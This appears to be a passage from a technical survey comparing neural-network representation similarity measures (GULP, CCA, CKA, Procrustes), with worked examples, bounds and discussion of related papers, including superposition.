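The 1,000-feature versions of A and B repeat the small versions' disagreement 500 times, each time in a separate direction. A task of norm 1 has to be divided among those directions, so the worst-case gap stays at 0.33. The GULP distance combines all 500 disagreements and grows by a factor of $\sqrt{500}$. It depends on both how many directions the networks differ in and how much they differ in each.

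However, a prediction gap of 7.6 is impossible on a task of norm 1. No direction has variance above 1, so neither probe can keep more than a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ of any task. The eigenvalues of $D$ therefore lie between $-1/(1+\lambda)$ and $1/(1+\lambda)$, and the worst-case gap is at most $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is below 1. Since this bound holds for any pair of networks, a GULP distance above $1/(1+\lambda)$ gives no tighter guarantee about individual tasks. This will usually be the case for wide layers and small $\lambda$.

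The true worst-case gap, by contrast, soon stops distinguishing between pairs of networks as $\lambda$ shrinks. Suppose one network's layer has 2,048 features and the other's has 512, all with some variance and none redundant. Some linear combination of the 2,048 must then be uncorrelated with all of the 512. If the task is to predict that combination, the narrow network's probe predicts zero everywhere, while the wide network's probe recovers nearly the whole task once $\lambda$ is far below that network's smallest variance. The worst-case gap therefore goes to 1 as $\lambda$ goes to 0, even if every feature of the narrow network is an exact linear function of the wide network's features.

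The squared GULP distance between those two layers goes to 1,536 (a distance of about 39) if the wide network linearly contains the narrow one, and to 2,560 (about 51) if their features are uncorrelated. The worst-case gap is 1 in both cases. It is only slightly smaller for layers of equal width, because one direction without a good counterpart in the other network is enough to bring it close to 1. So the trace formula may well give the more useful number for comparing networks at small $\lambda$, although it isn't the number the definition specifies.

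Anyone who does want the worst-case gap can get it from the tables that the trace formula already uses. It is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs, of the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_\phi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_\phi & \Sigma_\phi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_{\phi\psi} \\ -\Sigma_\psi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_{\phi\psi}^\top & -\Sigma_\psi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_\psi \end{pmatrix},$$

which has $k + \ell$ rows. The matching eigenvector lists the weights with which to combine the features of both networks to build a worst task. In the one-feature example the rows are $(0.5,\ 0.3)$ and $(-0.3,\ -0.5)$, and the eigenvalues are again $\pm 0.4$.

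### An earlier distance that kept the two apart

Feng, Zhai and colleagues (2020) defined a distance based on downstream predictions in *Transferred Discrepancy*, two years before GULP. For one task, they fit an output layer on each network's features and average the difference between the two networks' predictions. For a set of tasks, they take the largest of these averages.

They worked out the theory for ordinary least squares without a penalty. Their tasks are sums of two parts, one a combination of the first network's features and the other a combination of the second's, each part with norm at most 1. The answer depends on a list of correlations $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_p$, which come from pairing off directions in the two feature spaces so that each pair is as strongly correlated as possible. For two networks of equal width, the largest squared gap over these tasks tends to

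$$\max_j\; 2(1-\sigma_j)(1+\sigma_j)^2$$

as the number of inputs grows. Feng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for the average over random tasks of the same form. It equals $1$ minus the mean of the $\sigma_j^2$, times a constant that depends only on the width. Their maximum looks at one pair of directions and their average at all of them, which is the same contrast as between the worst-case gap and the GULP distance.

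Their maximum counts two weakly correlated directions as more different than two uncorrelated ones, which the 2022 definition does not do. The expression $2(1-\sigma)(1+\sigma)^2$ is 2 when $\sigma = 0$, but it rises to about 2.37 at $\sigma = 1/3$ before falling to 0 at $\sigma = 1$. This happens because the sum of two correlated parts has a larger norm than the sum of two uncorrelated parts, so the tasks differ in size. If every task has norm 1, the squared gap for a pair of directions is $1 - \sigma^2$, which falls steadily as the correlation increases.

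### The distance as an average over random tasks

Harvey and colleagues supply the exact interpretation of the trace formula. On $n$ inputs, a task is a list $y$ of $n$ target values. Let these values be random, with equal variance 1 and no correlation between different inputs. This is a *white* task distribution, and the values needn't be Gaussian. The list $Dy$ holds the differences between the two probes' fitted values, and the expected sum of its squares is

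$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Dy\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2 = d_\lambda^2(\phi,\psi),$$

where the last expression is the squared GULP distance computed on those $n$ inputs.

The left side is a sum over inputs, while the prediction gap is a mean over inputs. White tasks have mean square 1, and their average squared prediction gap is $d_\lambda^2/n$. On 10,000 images, the 1,000-feature versions of A and B, at distance 7.6, would have a root-mean-square gap of only about 0.08, a third of the average gap in the table. The gap is smaller because a white task on 10,000 images has 10,000 independent values, and the features can match only 1,000 directions among them. Neither probe can fit the remaining nine tenths of the task. As the number of images grows, the GULP distance approaches its population value, while the average gap on white tasks shrinks towards zero.

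Dividing by $n$ doesn't change the order of the pairs, though. On a fixed set of images, GULP distance ranks pairs of networks in the same order as the average difference between their probes' fitted values over white tasks. Random-label experiments, such as those in the 2022 paper, therefore test the average difference, not the maximum.

Harvey and colleagues also consider the best and worst cases, but for *decoding similarity*, the inner product of the two probes' predictions, $y^\top T_\phi T_\psi\, y$. Over tasks of fixed size, it ranges between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(T_\phi T_\psi + T_\psi T_\phi)$. The worst case can be low even when the networks agree. With more inputs than features, there is always a task that neither probe can predict at all. Two identical networks then have a worst-case similarity of 0 because both predict 0, although their prediction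 gap is also 0.

In a follow-up paper, *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025) computed the task on which two real representations were least similar. One was the last hidden layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the other was a person's brain activity in V4, a visual area, recorded while the person looked at the same 1,000 photographs. When they sorted the photographs by target value, the order seemed to follow colour or content to some extent. Such extreme tasks can point to a concrete difference between two representations, which a single similarity score can't do.

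### Whether real tasks resemble white ones

In a white task, two nearly identical photographs of the same cat get unrelated labels. But in tasks that people care about, similar inputs usually have similar labels, and the labels often follow distinctions that training has already made prominent in the features.

If the covariance matrix $C$ of the target values is known, it can replace the assumption that the targets are white. The expected sum of squared differences becomes $\operatorname{tr}(D\,C\,D)$, which is the squared GULP distance when $C$ is the identity. The choice of $C$ can change the result a good deal. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the probes on the two-feature networks A and B differ by 0.07 on the task $u_1$ and by 0.33 on $u_2$. If random tasks have equal variance along $u_1$ and $u_2$, the root-mean-square gap is 0.24. If 90% of the variance is along $u_1$, which both networks represent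 strongly, the gap falls to 0.12.

For large collections of inputs, Harvey and colleagues suggest drawing tasks from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions with a chosen covariance between the values at any two inputs. A length scale in that covariance sets how quickly the labels may change between similar inputs, and white tasks are the limit as the length scale goes to zero. *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* (2024) puts a Gaussian prior on the weights of a linear readout and compares the resulting distributions of predictions. This prior makes the covariance of the targets proportional to the network's Gram matrix, so the tasks depend on the network and are the ones that are easy for it.

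There is a little evidence on how much the white assumption matters in practice. In 2025, Harvey and colleagues replaced the identity with a covariance estimated from one person's V4 responses and compared 56 trained and untrained image networks. Among the trained networks, the resulting two-dimensional map grouped architectures much as CKA did. This is mildly reassuring because CKA corresponds to white tasks with a different penalty, but it rests on comparing two maps by eye, for one family of tasks.

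The experiments of Feng and colleagues point the other way. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, into five groups or into two, and trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then fitted a classifier on each network's frozen features and counted the test images on which the two classifiers disagreed:

| Both networks trained on | Two-group task | Five-group task | Ten-class task |
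|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups | 1.1% | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Two groups | 1.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% |

Some of the increase from left to right is inevitable, since predictions can disagree in more ways when there are more classes. But the number of classes can't explain why, on the same five-group task, one pair disagrees six times as often as the other. CKA gives one value per pair, and that value was higher for the networks trained on two groups. A likely explanation is that both of these networks represent the two-group distinction strongly and in the same way, but differ in the weaker features that finer tasks need. Someone who knows roughly which tasks the networks will be used for should therefore weight the average towards those tasks or simply fit the probes.

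### From predictions to errors

The abstract of the 2022 paper speaks of prediction performance, while the definition compares predictions. One controls the other through the triangle inequality. Let $p_\phi$ and $p_\psi$ be the two probes' predictions for the task $\eta$. The errors $p_\phi - \eta$ and $p_\psi - \eta$ are two sides of a triangle whose third side is $p_\phi - p_\psi$, so

$$\big|\,\|p_\phi - \eta\| - \|p_\psi - \eta\|\,\big| \;\le\; \|p_\phi - p_\psi\| \;\le\; d_\lambda(\phi,\psi)\,\|\eta\| .$$

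If the GULP distance is 0.1, the root-mean-square errors of the two probes differ by at most 0.1 on any task of norm 1. Their mean squared errors differ by at most 0.2, because neither root-mean-square error exceeds 1 (a ridge probe never does worse than predicting zero). The bound on the root-mean-square errors also holds when noisy labels replace $\eta$.

The converse fails on a single task, because two probes can have the same error and still make different predictions. In the earlier example, the networks have one feature each, $u$ and $v$, with correlation 0.6, and $\lambda = 1$. If the task is $u + v$, scaled to norm 1, both probes have the same error by symmetry, about 0.63. But one predicts $0.45u$ and the other $0.45v$, which differ by 0.40. A benchmark that reports only errors would give the two networks the same score.

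The same thing can happen with trained networks. Feng and colleagues report that a network trained on five groups reaches about 80% accuracy on the ten-class task. Their pair disagreed on 21% of the images, about half of the 40% maximum possible at that accuracy.

If two networks have equal errors on *every* task, however, they make equal predictions. The squared error on a task is $\|(I - T_\phi)\eta\|^2$. If this equals the other network's error for all $\eta$, then $(I - T_\phi)^2 = (I - T_\psi)^2$. Neither $I - T_\phi$ nor $I - T_\psi$ has negative eigenvalues, so the two operators must be equal. In the example, the networks' errors differ on the task $u$, where they are 0.50 and 0.85. This supports the view of Boix-Adserà and colleagues that two representations are similar if and only if they are equally useful for linear transfer, as long as "equally useful" covers all tasks and not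 just a handful of benchmarks.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

Both probes have to use the same $\lambda$ on features scaled to total variance 1. Otherwise the guarantee can fail even when a network is compared with itself. Along a direction of variance 0.01, a probe with $\lambda = 0.001$ keeps 91% of the task and a probe with $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps 9%. The gap for that task is 0.82, although the GULP distance is 0. The guarantee therefore may not hold when $\lambda$ is tuned separately for each network, as careful engineers normally do.

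The guarantee also scales with the target's standard deviation, regardless of its mean. If the target is a temperature with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a GULP distance of 0.1 allows a gap of up to 2 degrees.

The guarantee requires inputs from the distribution on which the distance was computed. If that distribution shifts after the probes are fitted, but no kind of input becomes more than four times as common, the squared gap between their predictions grows at most fourfold, so the gap at most doubles. The distance puts no limit on the gap for inputs that never occurred in the original distribution.

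The definition also assumes unlimited training data. With a finite set of labelled examples, two probes fitted to separate samples will differ even if they use the same network, because each fits some of the noise in its own labels. The bound still holds exactly for the fitted values if both probes train on the same $n$ inputs with the same labels and the distance is computed on those inputs. This is true whatever the labels are, because a noisy list of labels is just another task. The bound doesn't extend to the probes' predictions for new inputs.

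The theory concerns squared error, but a classifier's decisions depend only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls. A small prediction gap can therefore flip many decisions if many predictions lie close to the threshold. If one probe's predictions all lie at least 0.5 from the threshold, a gap of 0.05 can change at most $(0.05/0.5)^2$, or 1%, of the decisions, but if they lie only 0.05 from it, the same gap could change all of them. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear classifier, also fits its weights by a criterion other than squared error. Boix-Adserà and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, GULP did not predict how much such classifiers differ.

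## How the distance relates to CCA, CKA and Procrustes

CCA, CKA and the Procrustes distance compare the shapes of two sets of feature vectors, and their definitions don't mention predictors or tasks. Researchers have mostly argued over which changes of shape a comparison should ignore. The GULP distance is nevertheless closely related to all three. At $\lambda = 0$ it reduces to a form of CCA, at very large $\lambda$ it depends on the same quantities as CKA, and inequalities relate it to the Procrustes distance.

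CCA, CKA and GULP all add up the squared correlations $c_{ij}^2$ between the principal coordinates of $\phi$ and $\psi$, but with different weights. As in the trace formula, $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between the $i$th coordinate of $\phi$ and the $j$th of $\psi$, and $s_i$ is the variance of $\phi$ along its $i$th principal direction. Similarly, $t_j$ is the variance of $\psi$ along its $j$th principal direction.

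### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA starts with the linear combination of $\phi$'s features and the linear combination of $\psi$'s features that correlate most strongly, and calls their correlation $\rho_1$. It then finds the best pair of combinations uncorrelated with those already chosen, and so on until the narrower layer has no directions left. If the narrower layer has $p$ units, a common summary is the mean squared correlation

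$$\text{CCA} = \frac1p \sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i^2 = \frac1p \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}^2 .$$

The variances $s_i$ and $t_j$ don't appear. Multiplying either network's features by an invertible matrix leaves the result unchanged, because the same linear combinations are still available. Kornblith and colleagues credit Raghu and colleagues (2017) with the argument that such changes should be ignored because the next layer can undo them.

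Kornblith and colleagues object that an index that is invariant to invertible linear transformations can't compare wide layers. Suppose two layers each have at least as many units as there are inputs, and the feature vectors of the inputs are linearly independent in both. Then some invertible matrix turns one layer's activations into the other's exactly, so the index must give both layers the same score against any third network. Comparing the layers by their probes fails for the same reason, because an unpenalised probe on either layer reproduces every list of targets and the fitted values never differ. Some convolutional networks do have layers with more units than their training set has images.

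Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA discards variances. In the linear case, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of largest variance, so stretching the features changes what a network learns next. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to develop similar large principal components, but CCA gives two networks the same score whether they match only in their large components or only in their small ones. The discarded scale can also carry structure. In the Transformer translation networks that Kornblith and colleagues examined, one step multiplies each unit by its own factor. CCA scores are the same before and after that step, whereas CKA shows a regular alternation between two types of sublayer after the factors are applied.

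Two variants of CCA bring some of the scale back. SVCCA first keeps only enough principal directions to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 99%, and then runs CCA on those. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain mean of the correlations with a weighted one:

$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_{m} \big|\mathbb{E}\, h_i(X)\,\phi_m(X)\big| ,$$

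where $h_i$ is the $i$th combination of $\phi$'s features, scaled to variance 1, and $\phi_m$ is the $m$th unit. Combinations that account for more of the activity in $\phi$ get larger weights. The absolute values make the weights depend on the individual units, so even a rotation can change the score.

Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the terms inside $\alpha_i$ and the correlations gives the $R^2$ of a linear regression that predicts $\phi$'s features from $\psi$'s. When the total variance is 1, this $R^2$ equals $\sum_{i,j} s_i c_{ij}^2$. It weights each direction by its variance in $\phi$ but ignores the variances in $\psi$.

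### Centred kernel alignment

Linear CKA uses the variances of both networks:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|\Sigma_{\phi\psi}\|_F^2}{\|\Sigma_\phi\|_F\,\|\Sigma_\psi\|_F} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} s_i\, t_j\, c_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j t_j^2}} .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. On a set of $n$ inputs, it equals, up to a constant factor, the inner product of the two centred Gram matrices, whose entries measure how similar each network's representations of two inputs are. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between these matrices.

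CKA does not change when the features are rotated or reflected, or when the whole layer is shifted or multiplied by one number. Kornblith and colleagues recommend it because it still works when a layer has more units than there are inputs, treats both networks symmetrically and needs no matrix decomposition. CKA can also use other kernels in place of the inner product, but they found a Gaussian kernel gave similar results in most experiments.

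### The Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance comes from the statistical study of shapes. It rotates or reflects one set of feature vectors to lie as close as possible to the other and measures what is left:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(X) - Q\,\psi(X)\|^2 = 2 - 2\sum_i \sigma_i ,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{\phi\psi}$. The 2 is the sum of the two total variances. If the layers have different widths, Harvey and colleagues pad the narrower one with zeros. As *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) notes, the squared distance for normalised features lies between 0 and 2.

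After centring and scaling, Procrustes ignores the same changes as CKA. Computing the distance also gives the best rotation, which can be useful by itself. Kornblith and colleagues mention earlier work that used this rotation to align word vectors from different languages, where it did better than CCA.

Procrustes adds up the singular values $\sigma_i$, while the numerator of CKA adds up their squares, so weak directions count for more in Procrustes. For the two-feature networks A and B from earlier, the singular values are 0.67 and 0.22. The smaller one contributes a quarter of the sum but only a tenth of the sum of squares.

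CCA can also be written as a Procrustes problem on *whitened* features, which a linear map has made uncorrelated with variance 1 each. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) shows that maximising the total correlation in CCA is the same as finding the best rotation between two sets of whitened features. Its general method is to transform each network's features and then apply Procrustes. Harvey and colleagues describe a version with partial whitening, where a setting $\alpha$ runs from 0 (full whitening) to 1 (none). Up to an overall scale, this is equivalent to a ridge penalty of $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to $\lambda = 1$.

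### The measures on small examples

The next table gives each measure for three pairs. The first is A and B, which contain the same two functions, with variances 0.9 and 0.1 in A and 0.5 and 0.5 in B. The other two pairs illustrate the objection about large and small components. In both, each network has one feature of variance 0.9 and one of variance 0.1. One pair shares the high-variance feature and the other shares the low-variance one. The remaining features are all uncorrelated.

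| Measure | A and B | Pair sharing only the strong feature | Pair sharing only the weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Regression $R^2$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| CKA | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| GULP distance, λ = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.27 |

High values mean similar networks in the first four rows and different networks in the last two. CCA treats A and B as identical and can't tell the other two pairs apart. CKA and GULP both separate those pairs but can rank A and B differently. CKA rates the pair that shares only the strong feature as more similar than A and B, because the strong feature largely determines its value. GULP at $\lambda = 0.1$ puts A and B closer together than that pair. A probe with that penalty still recovers half of a feature with variance 0.1, so losing the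 feature altogether increases the distance more than having it at a different strength. At $\lambda = 1$, GULP gives the same order as CKA, with distances of 0.28 for A and B and 0.13 for the pair sharing the strong feature.

### From CCA to CKA by raising the penalty

*Ridge-CCA*, which Vinod introduced in 1976 for features that are nearly redundant, adds the ridge penalty to both covariance matrices. Boix-Adserà and colleagues define it as

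$$\rho_\lambda = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_\phi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_{\phi\psi}\Sigma_\psi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_{\phi\psi}^\top\big) = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, c_{ij}^2 ,$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the two networks' shrinkage factors. This is exactly the overlap term in the trace formula. Ridge-CCA is the inner product of the two kernels $k_\phi$ and $k_\psi$, and the GULP distance is the straight-line distance between them:

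$$d_\lambda^2 = \sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_j g_j^2 - 2\rho_\lambda .$$

For $\lambda > 0$, it ignores orthogonal transformations but not invertible ones in general, like GULP.

Setting $\lambda = 0$ makes every shrinkage factor 1. For two layers of the same width $k$, this leaves

$$d_0^2 = 2k - 2\sum_i \rho_i^2 = 2k\,(1 - \text{CCA}) .$$

For layers of different widths, $2k$ becomes $k + \ell$, and the two measures can give very different results. When a layer of 2,048 features linearly contains one of 512, the mean squared correlation is 1 but the GULP distance is about 39, because CCA does not count the directions that only the wider layer has.

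At the other extreme, when $\lambda$ is much larger than every variance, $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ is close to $s_i/\lambda$. Multiplying the distance by $\lambda$ keeps it from vanishing, and in the limit

$$\lambda^2 d_\lambda^2 \;\to\; \sum_i s_i^2 + \sum_j t_j^2 - 2\sum_{i,j} s_i t_j c_{ij}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big(\phi(X)^\top\phi(X') - \psi(X)^\top\psi(X')\big)^2 .$$

On a finite set of inputs, the right-hand side is the squared distance between the two Gram matrices, divided by $n^2$. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the same two matrices.

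A distance and an angle can rank pairs of networks in opposite orders. A and B have a CKA of 0.78, and $\lambda d_\lambda$ tends to 0.57 for them. Two networks with 1,000 features of equal variance each and no correlation between the networks have a CKA of 0, yet $\lambda d_\lambda$ tends to only 0.045. When a layer spreads its variance over many directions, its Gram matrix is small, and heavily penalised probes on it give outputs close to zero. The probes on the two uncorrelated networks therefore nearly agree. Boix-Adserà and colleagues attribute the imperfect relationship between CKA and GULP on real networks at large $\lambda$ to this difference in normalisation.

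Dividing ridge-CCA by the sizes of the two kernels removes the effect. Kornblith and colleagues derived this normalization in an appendix three years before GULP. The normalized value is the cosine of the angle between the kernels. For layers of equal width, it equals CCA at $\lambda = 0$ and approaches CKA as $\lambda$ grows. For A and B, it falls steadily from 1 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0.96 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.83 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.79 at $\lambda = 10$, approaching the CKA value of 0.78. The GULP distance, in contrast, rises and then falls.

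They decided against using it because choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation would take a lot of computation, the result would depend on the sample size, and a penalty chosen to improve a mapping between networks would make the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reply that ridge probes give similarity a meaning, and that an adjustable $\lambda$ is useful because it shows the relations between networks at different resolutions. This answers the objection about meaning, but it helps with choosing $\lambda$ only if the penalty of the downstream probes is already known.

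### What the triangle inequality adds

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* turns CKA into the dissimilarity $1 - \text{CKA}$, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For example, suppose network P has the single feature $u_1$, Q has the single feature $u_2$, uncorrelated with $u_1$, and M has both features with equal variance. The dissimilarity is 0.29 between P and M, 0.29 between M and Q, and 1 between P and Q, more than the 0.59 that the triangle inequality would allow.

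The error grows with the number of steps. If we save a network at eleven points in training while its Gram matrix turns through a right angle, 9 degrees at a time, $1 - \text{CKA}$ is about 0.012 for each step and 0.12 in total, but it is 1 between the first and last versions. A researcher who clusters networks by linking near neighbours could put these two in the same group because each step between them is small. With a true distance, the ends of a path can't be farther apart than the path's length.

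Taking the square root of $1 - \text{CKA}$ fixes this. When the two Gram matrices are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is $2(1 - \text{CKA})$, so $\sqrt{1 - \text{CKA}}$ is a straight-line distance up to a constant factor and obeys the triangle inequality. In the example, the three distances become 0.54, 0.54 and 1. Boix-Adserà and colleagues set $d_{\text{CKA}}^2 = 1 - \text{CKA}$ and state that this does not yield a pseudometric, which is true of $1 - \text{CKA}$ but not of its square root, $d_{\text{CKA}}$.

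Squared distances, including the squared GULP and Procrustes distances, do not in general satisfy the triangle inequality. The 2022 paper's formula for "Procrustes" gives the squared distance, so a user who wants the inequality to hold needs to take the square root first. Once the root is taken for each measure, GULP has no advantage over CKA or Procrustes in satisfying the inequality.

GULP and $\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}}$ satisfy the triangle inequality and are also Euclidean distances. Under each measure, every network corresponds to a point in a high-dimensional Euclidean space, and the measure is the straight-line distance between points. When a method uses these pairwise distances to draw a two-dimensional map of many networks, any distortion therefore comes from reducing the number of dimensions.

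### CKA, CCA and GULP as comparisons of decoders

Harvey and colleagues put CKA, CCA and GULP into one family by changing what the linear predictor, or *decoder*, pays for. For a task $\eta$, their decoder chooses the weights $w$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(X)\,w^\top\phi(X)\big] - \tfrac12\Big(a\,\mathbb{E}\big(w^\top\phi(X)\big)^2 + b\,\|w\|^2\Big) .$$

The first term is larger when the predictions line up with the target. The penalty grows with the size of the output, weighted by $a$, and the size of the weights, weighted by $b$. Harvey and colleagues compare the output penalty to the energy a neuron uses to fire and the weight penalty to the resources needed to maintain strong synapses. The solution is $w = (a\Sigma_\phi + bI)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X)\eta(X)$, which is ridge regression when $a = 1$ and $b = \lambda$.

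They then average over white tasks and obtain the familiar measures for different values of $a$ and $b$:

| Measure | $a$ | $b$ | Share of a component that the decoder returns | Comparison of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 0 | $1$ | cosine |
| GULP | 1 | $\lambda$ | $s/(s+\lambda)$ | distance |
| Linear CKA | 0 | any positive number | $s/b$ | cosine |
| ENSD | 0 | $\sum s_i^2 / \sum s_i$ | $s/b$ | inner product |

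ENSD, the "effective number of shared dimensions", is a recent measure from neuroscience. It is 1.22 for A and B. The CCA entry assumes two layers of the same width. In the cosine rows, the cosine is the mean inner product of the two outputs over tasks, divided by their root-mean-square sizes, rather than the mean of the cosines for the individual tasks.

So CKA has an exact interpretation in terms of predictions, but the predictor is crude. With $a = 0$, each unit's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. If a layer has ten near-copies of one unit, the decoder counts the same evidence ten times. Its output also grows in proportion to the activations' variance instead of settling at the target's value. Ridge regression behaves this way only when the penalty is so heavy that it removes nearly all of the signal, and tuning $\lambda$ for accuracy would rarely produce such a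 penalty. CCA's decoder has the opposite weakness. It recovers even the lowest-variance directions in full, which is realistic only with practically unlimited data. GULP at a moderate $\lambda$ therefore describes the most plausible probe of the three.

### Procrustes and the number of differing directions

No choice of $a$ and $b$ produces the Procrustes distance. Like the other measures, it depends on the features only through their Gram matrices, but it compares those matrices using the Bures distance from quantum information theory. Harvey and colleagues adapt inequalities from that field to relate the Procrustes distance to the average difference between decoders.

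For ridge probes, their result concerns the Procrustes distance $P$ between *partially* whitened features, $(\Sigma_\phi+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\phi$ and $(\Sigma_\psi+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\psi$. Write $S$ for the sum of all the shrinkage factors of both networks. As before, let $\mu_i$ be the eigenvalues of $D$, the operator that gives the difference between the two probes' predictions. Then

$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; d_\lambda^2 \;\le\; \frac{2S P^2 - P^4}{R}, \qquad R = \frac{\big(\sum_i |\mu_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2} .$$

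$R$ is a *participation ratio*, which here gives a smooth count of the directions in which the two probes' predictions differ. If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, $R = m$. If one eigenvalue is much larger than all the others combined, $R$ is close to 1.

For A and B at $\lambda = 0.1$, the squared Procrustes distance between the partially whitened features is 0.044 and $R$ is 1.38. The inequalities place the GULP distance between 0.04 and 0.44. The actual value is 0.34, so the bounds hold, but they are wide even in two dimensions.

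The right-hand inequality means that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small difference between decoders. A small difference between decoders implies a small Procrustes distance only if $R$ is small too. For example, suppose two uncorrelated networks each have 500 equally strong directions, and both Gram matrices are rescaled to trace 1. The squared Procrustes distance is 2, its maximum, but the distance between the Gram matrices is only 0.06, because the disagreement is spread over 1,000 directions. With the same scaling and $R = 2$, the distance between the Gram matrices could be as large as 1.41. Harvey and colleagues conclude that Procrustes is the stricter notion of similarity.

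These bounds apply to the usual Procrustes distance, computed on unwhitened features, only in the limit of large $\lambda$, where partial whitening does little more than rescale the features. At smaller $\lambda$ the link is looser. Even so, when Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared ImageNet networks, they found a surprisingly strong correlation between GULP and the usual Procrustes distance at some values of $\lambda$. The bounds are compatible with that correlation but don't explain it.

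### When a high score on one measure implies a high score on another

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a one-way relation between CKA, Procrustes and a third score that neuroscientists often use. The third score is the share of variance in one network's features that a linear map from the other network's features can predict. Yamins and Nayebi call it the ridge score, although their proof allows any linear map plus a constant.

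The proof starts by assuming that CKA is near 1, which means the two centred Gram matrices are nearly equal after rescaling one of them. By a standard inequality, some rotation and a single scale factor then bring one network's activations close to the other's, so the Procrustes fit is good. This scaled rotation is a linear map, and the best linear map must predict at least as well, so the ridge score is also high.

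How high CKA must be is another matter. With total variance 1, their bound on the share of variance left unexplained is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\text{CKA})}{R_\psi}},$$

where $r$ is the rank of the difference between the rescaled Gram matrices, at most $k+\ell$, and $R_\psi = 1/\sum_j t_j^2$ is the participation ratio of the target network's own variances. Take two layers of 512 units with $r = 1{,}024$ and $R_\psi = 50$. A CKA of 0.99 then guarantees only that no more than 64% of the variance goes unexplained, and guaranteeing 10% takes a CKA of about 0.9998. Real pairs may do far better than this worst case. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a faster rate for families of networks whose rank stays fixed and whose nonzero variances stay well above zero. Still, a CKA of 0.9 or 0.95 isn't enough for the general theorem to say much about wide layers.

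The reverse implication fails completely, as they show by copying units. Start with a layer that has two uncorrelated units of equal variance. One network contains $M$ copies of the first unit and one of the second, and the other contains one copy of the first and $M$ of the second. Dividing the outgoing weights among the copies leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Each layer predicts the other perfectly, so the ridge score is 1, but

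$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

which tends to 0 as $M$ grows. At $M = 9$ it is already 0.22. After scaling, the two networks have variances of 0.9 and 0.1 in opposite orders, so the first is the same as network A.

Yamins and Nayebi consider the number of copies of a unit irrelevant to the task and propose correcting for it by weighting each distinct unit equally. They show that with this correction, and under conditions that rule out redundant units, near-perfect linear prediction implies that CKA is close to 1.

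How much the copies matter depends on how the features will be used. A probe with no penalty and plenty of data makes the same predictions from both of the networks above. A ridge probe with $\lambda = 0.1$ recovers 90% of the duplicated feature and half of the other, so the two networks' probes disagree, with a GULP distance of 0.57 at $M = 9$. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, that distance falls to about 0.001. In this case, $\lambda$ controls how much the copies affect the GULP distance, whereas they always affect CKA and have no effect on CCA.

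### Features in superposition

All the linear measures can mislead researchers who want to know whether two networks have learned the same underlying features. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, model it as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists $n$ features, $y$ lists the activations of $m < n$ units, and the matrix $A$ compresses $z$ into $y$. They assume the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

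For two networks with the same features but different matrices $A_a$ and $A_b$, CKA tends to the cosine between $A_a^\top A_a$ and $A_b^\top A_b$ as the number of inputs grows. This limit depends only on the matrices, not on the features themselves. If the entries of both matrices are random and independent, CKA is roughly $m/n$ when the number of units $m$ is much smaller than the number of features $n$. Two such networks that each represent the same 1,000 features in 100 units would have a CKA of about 0.09.

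The ranking could also be wrong in Liu and colleagues' simulations, where pairs that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them but compressed them more heavily. If only a few features are active for any one input, however, a suitable nonlinear decoder can recover them all from the activations. Liu and colleagues trained such decoders, called sparse autoencoders, and comparing the recovered features largely removed the problem in simulations. For pretrained vision and language models, the recovered features also aligned better than the raw activations, which is consistent with superposition but doesn't establish how much of it there is. For real networks, $m/n$ is probably too pessimistic, since networks trained on similar data are unlikely to compress their features completely independently.

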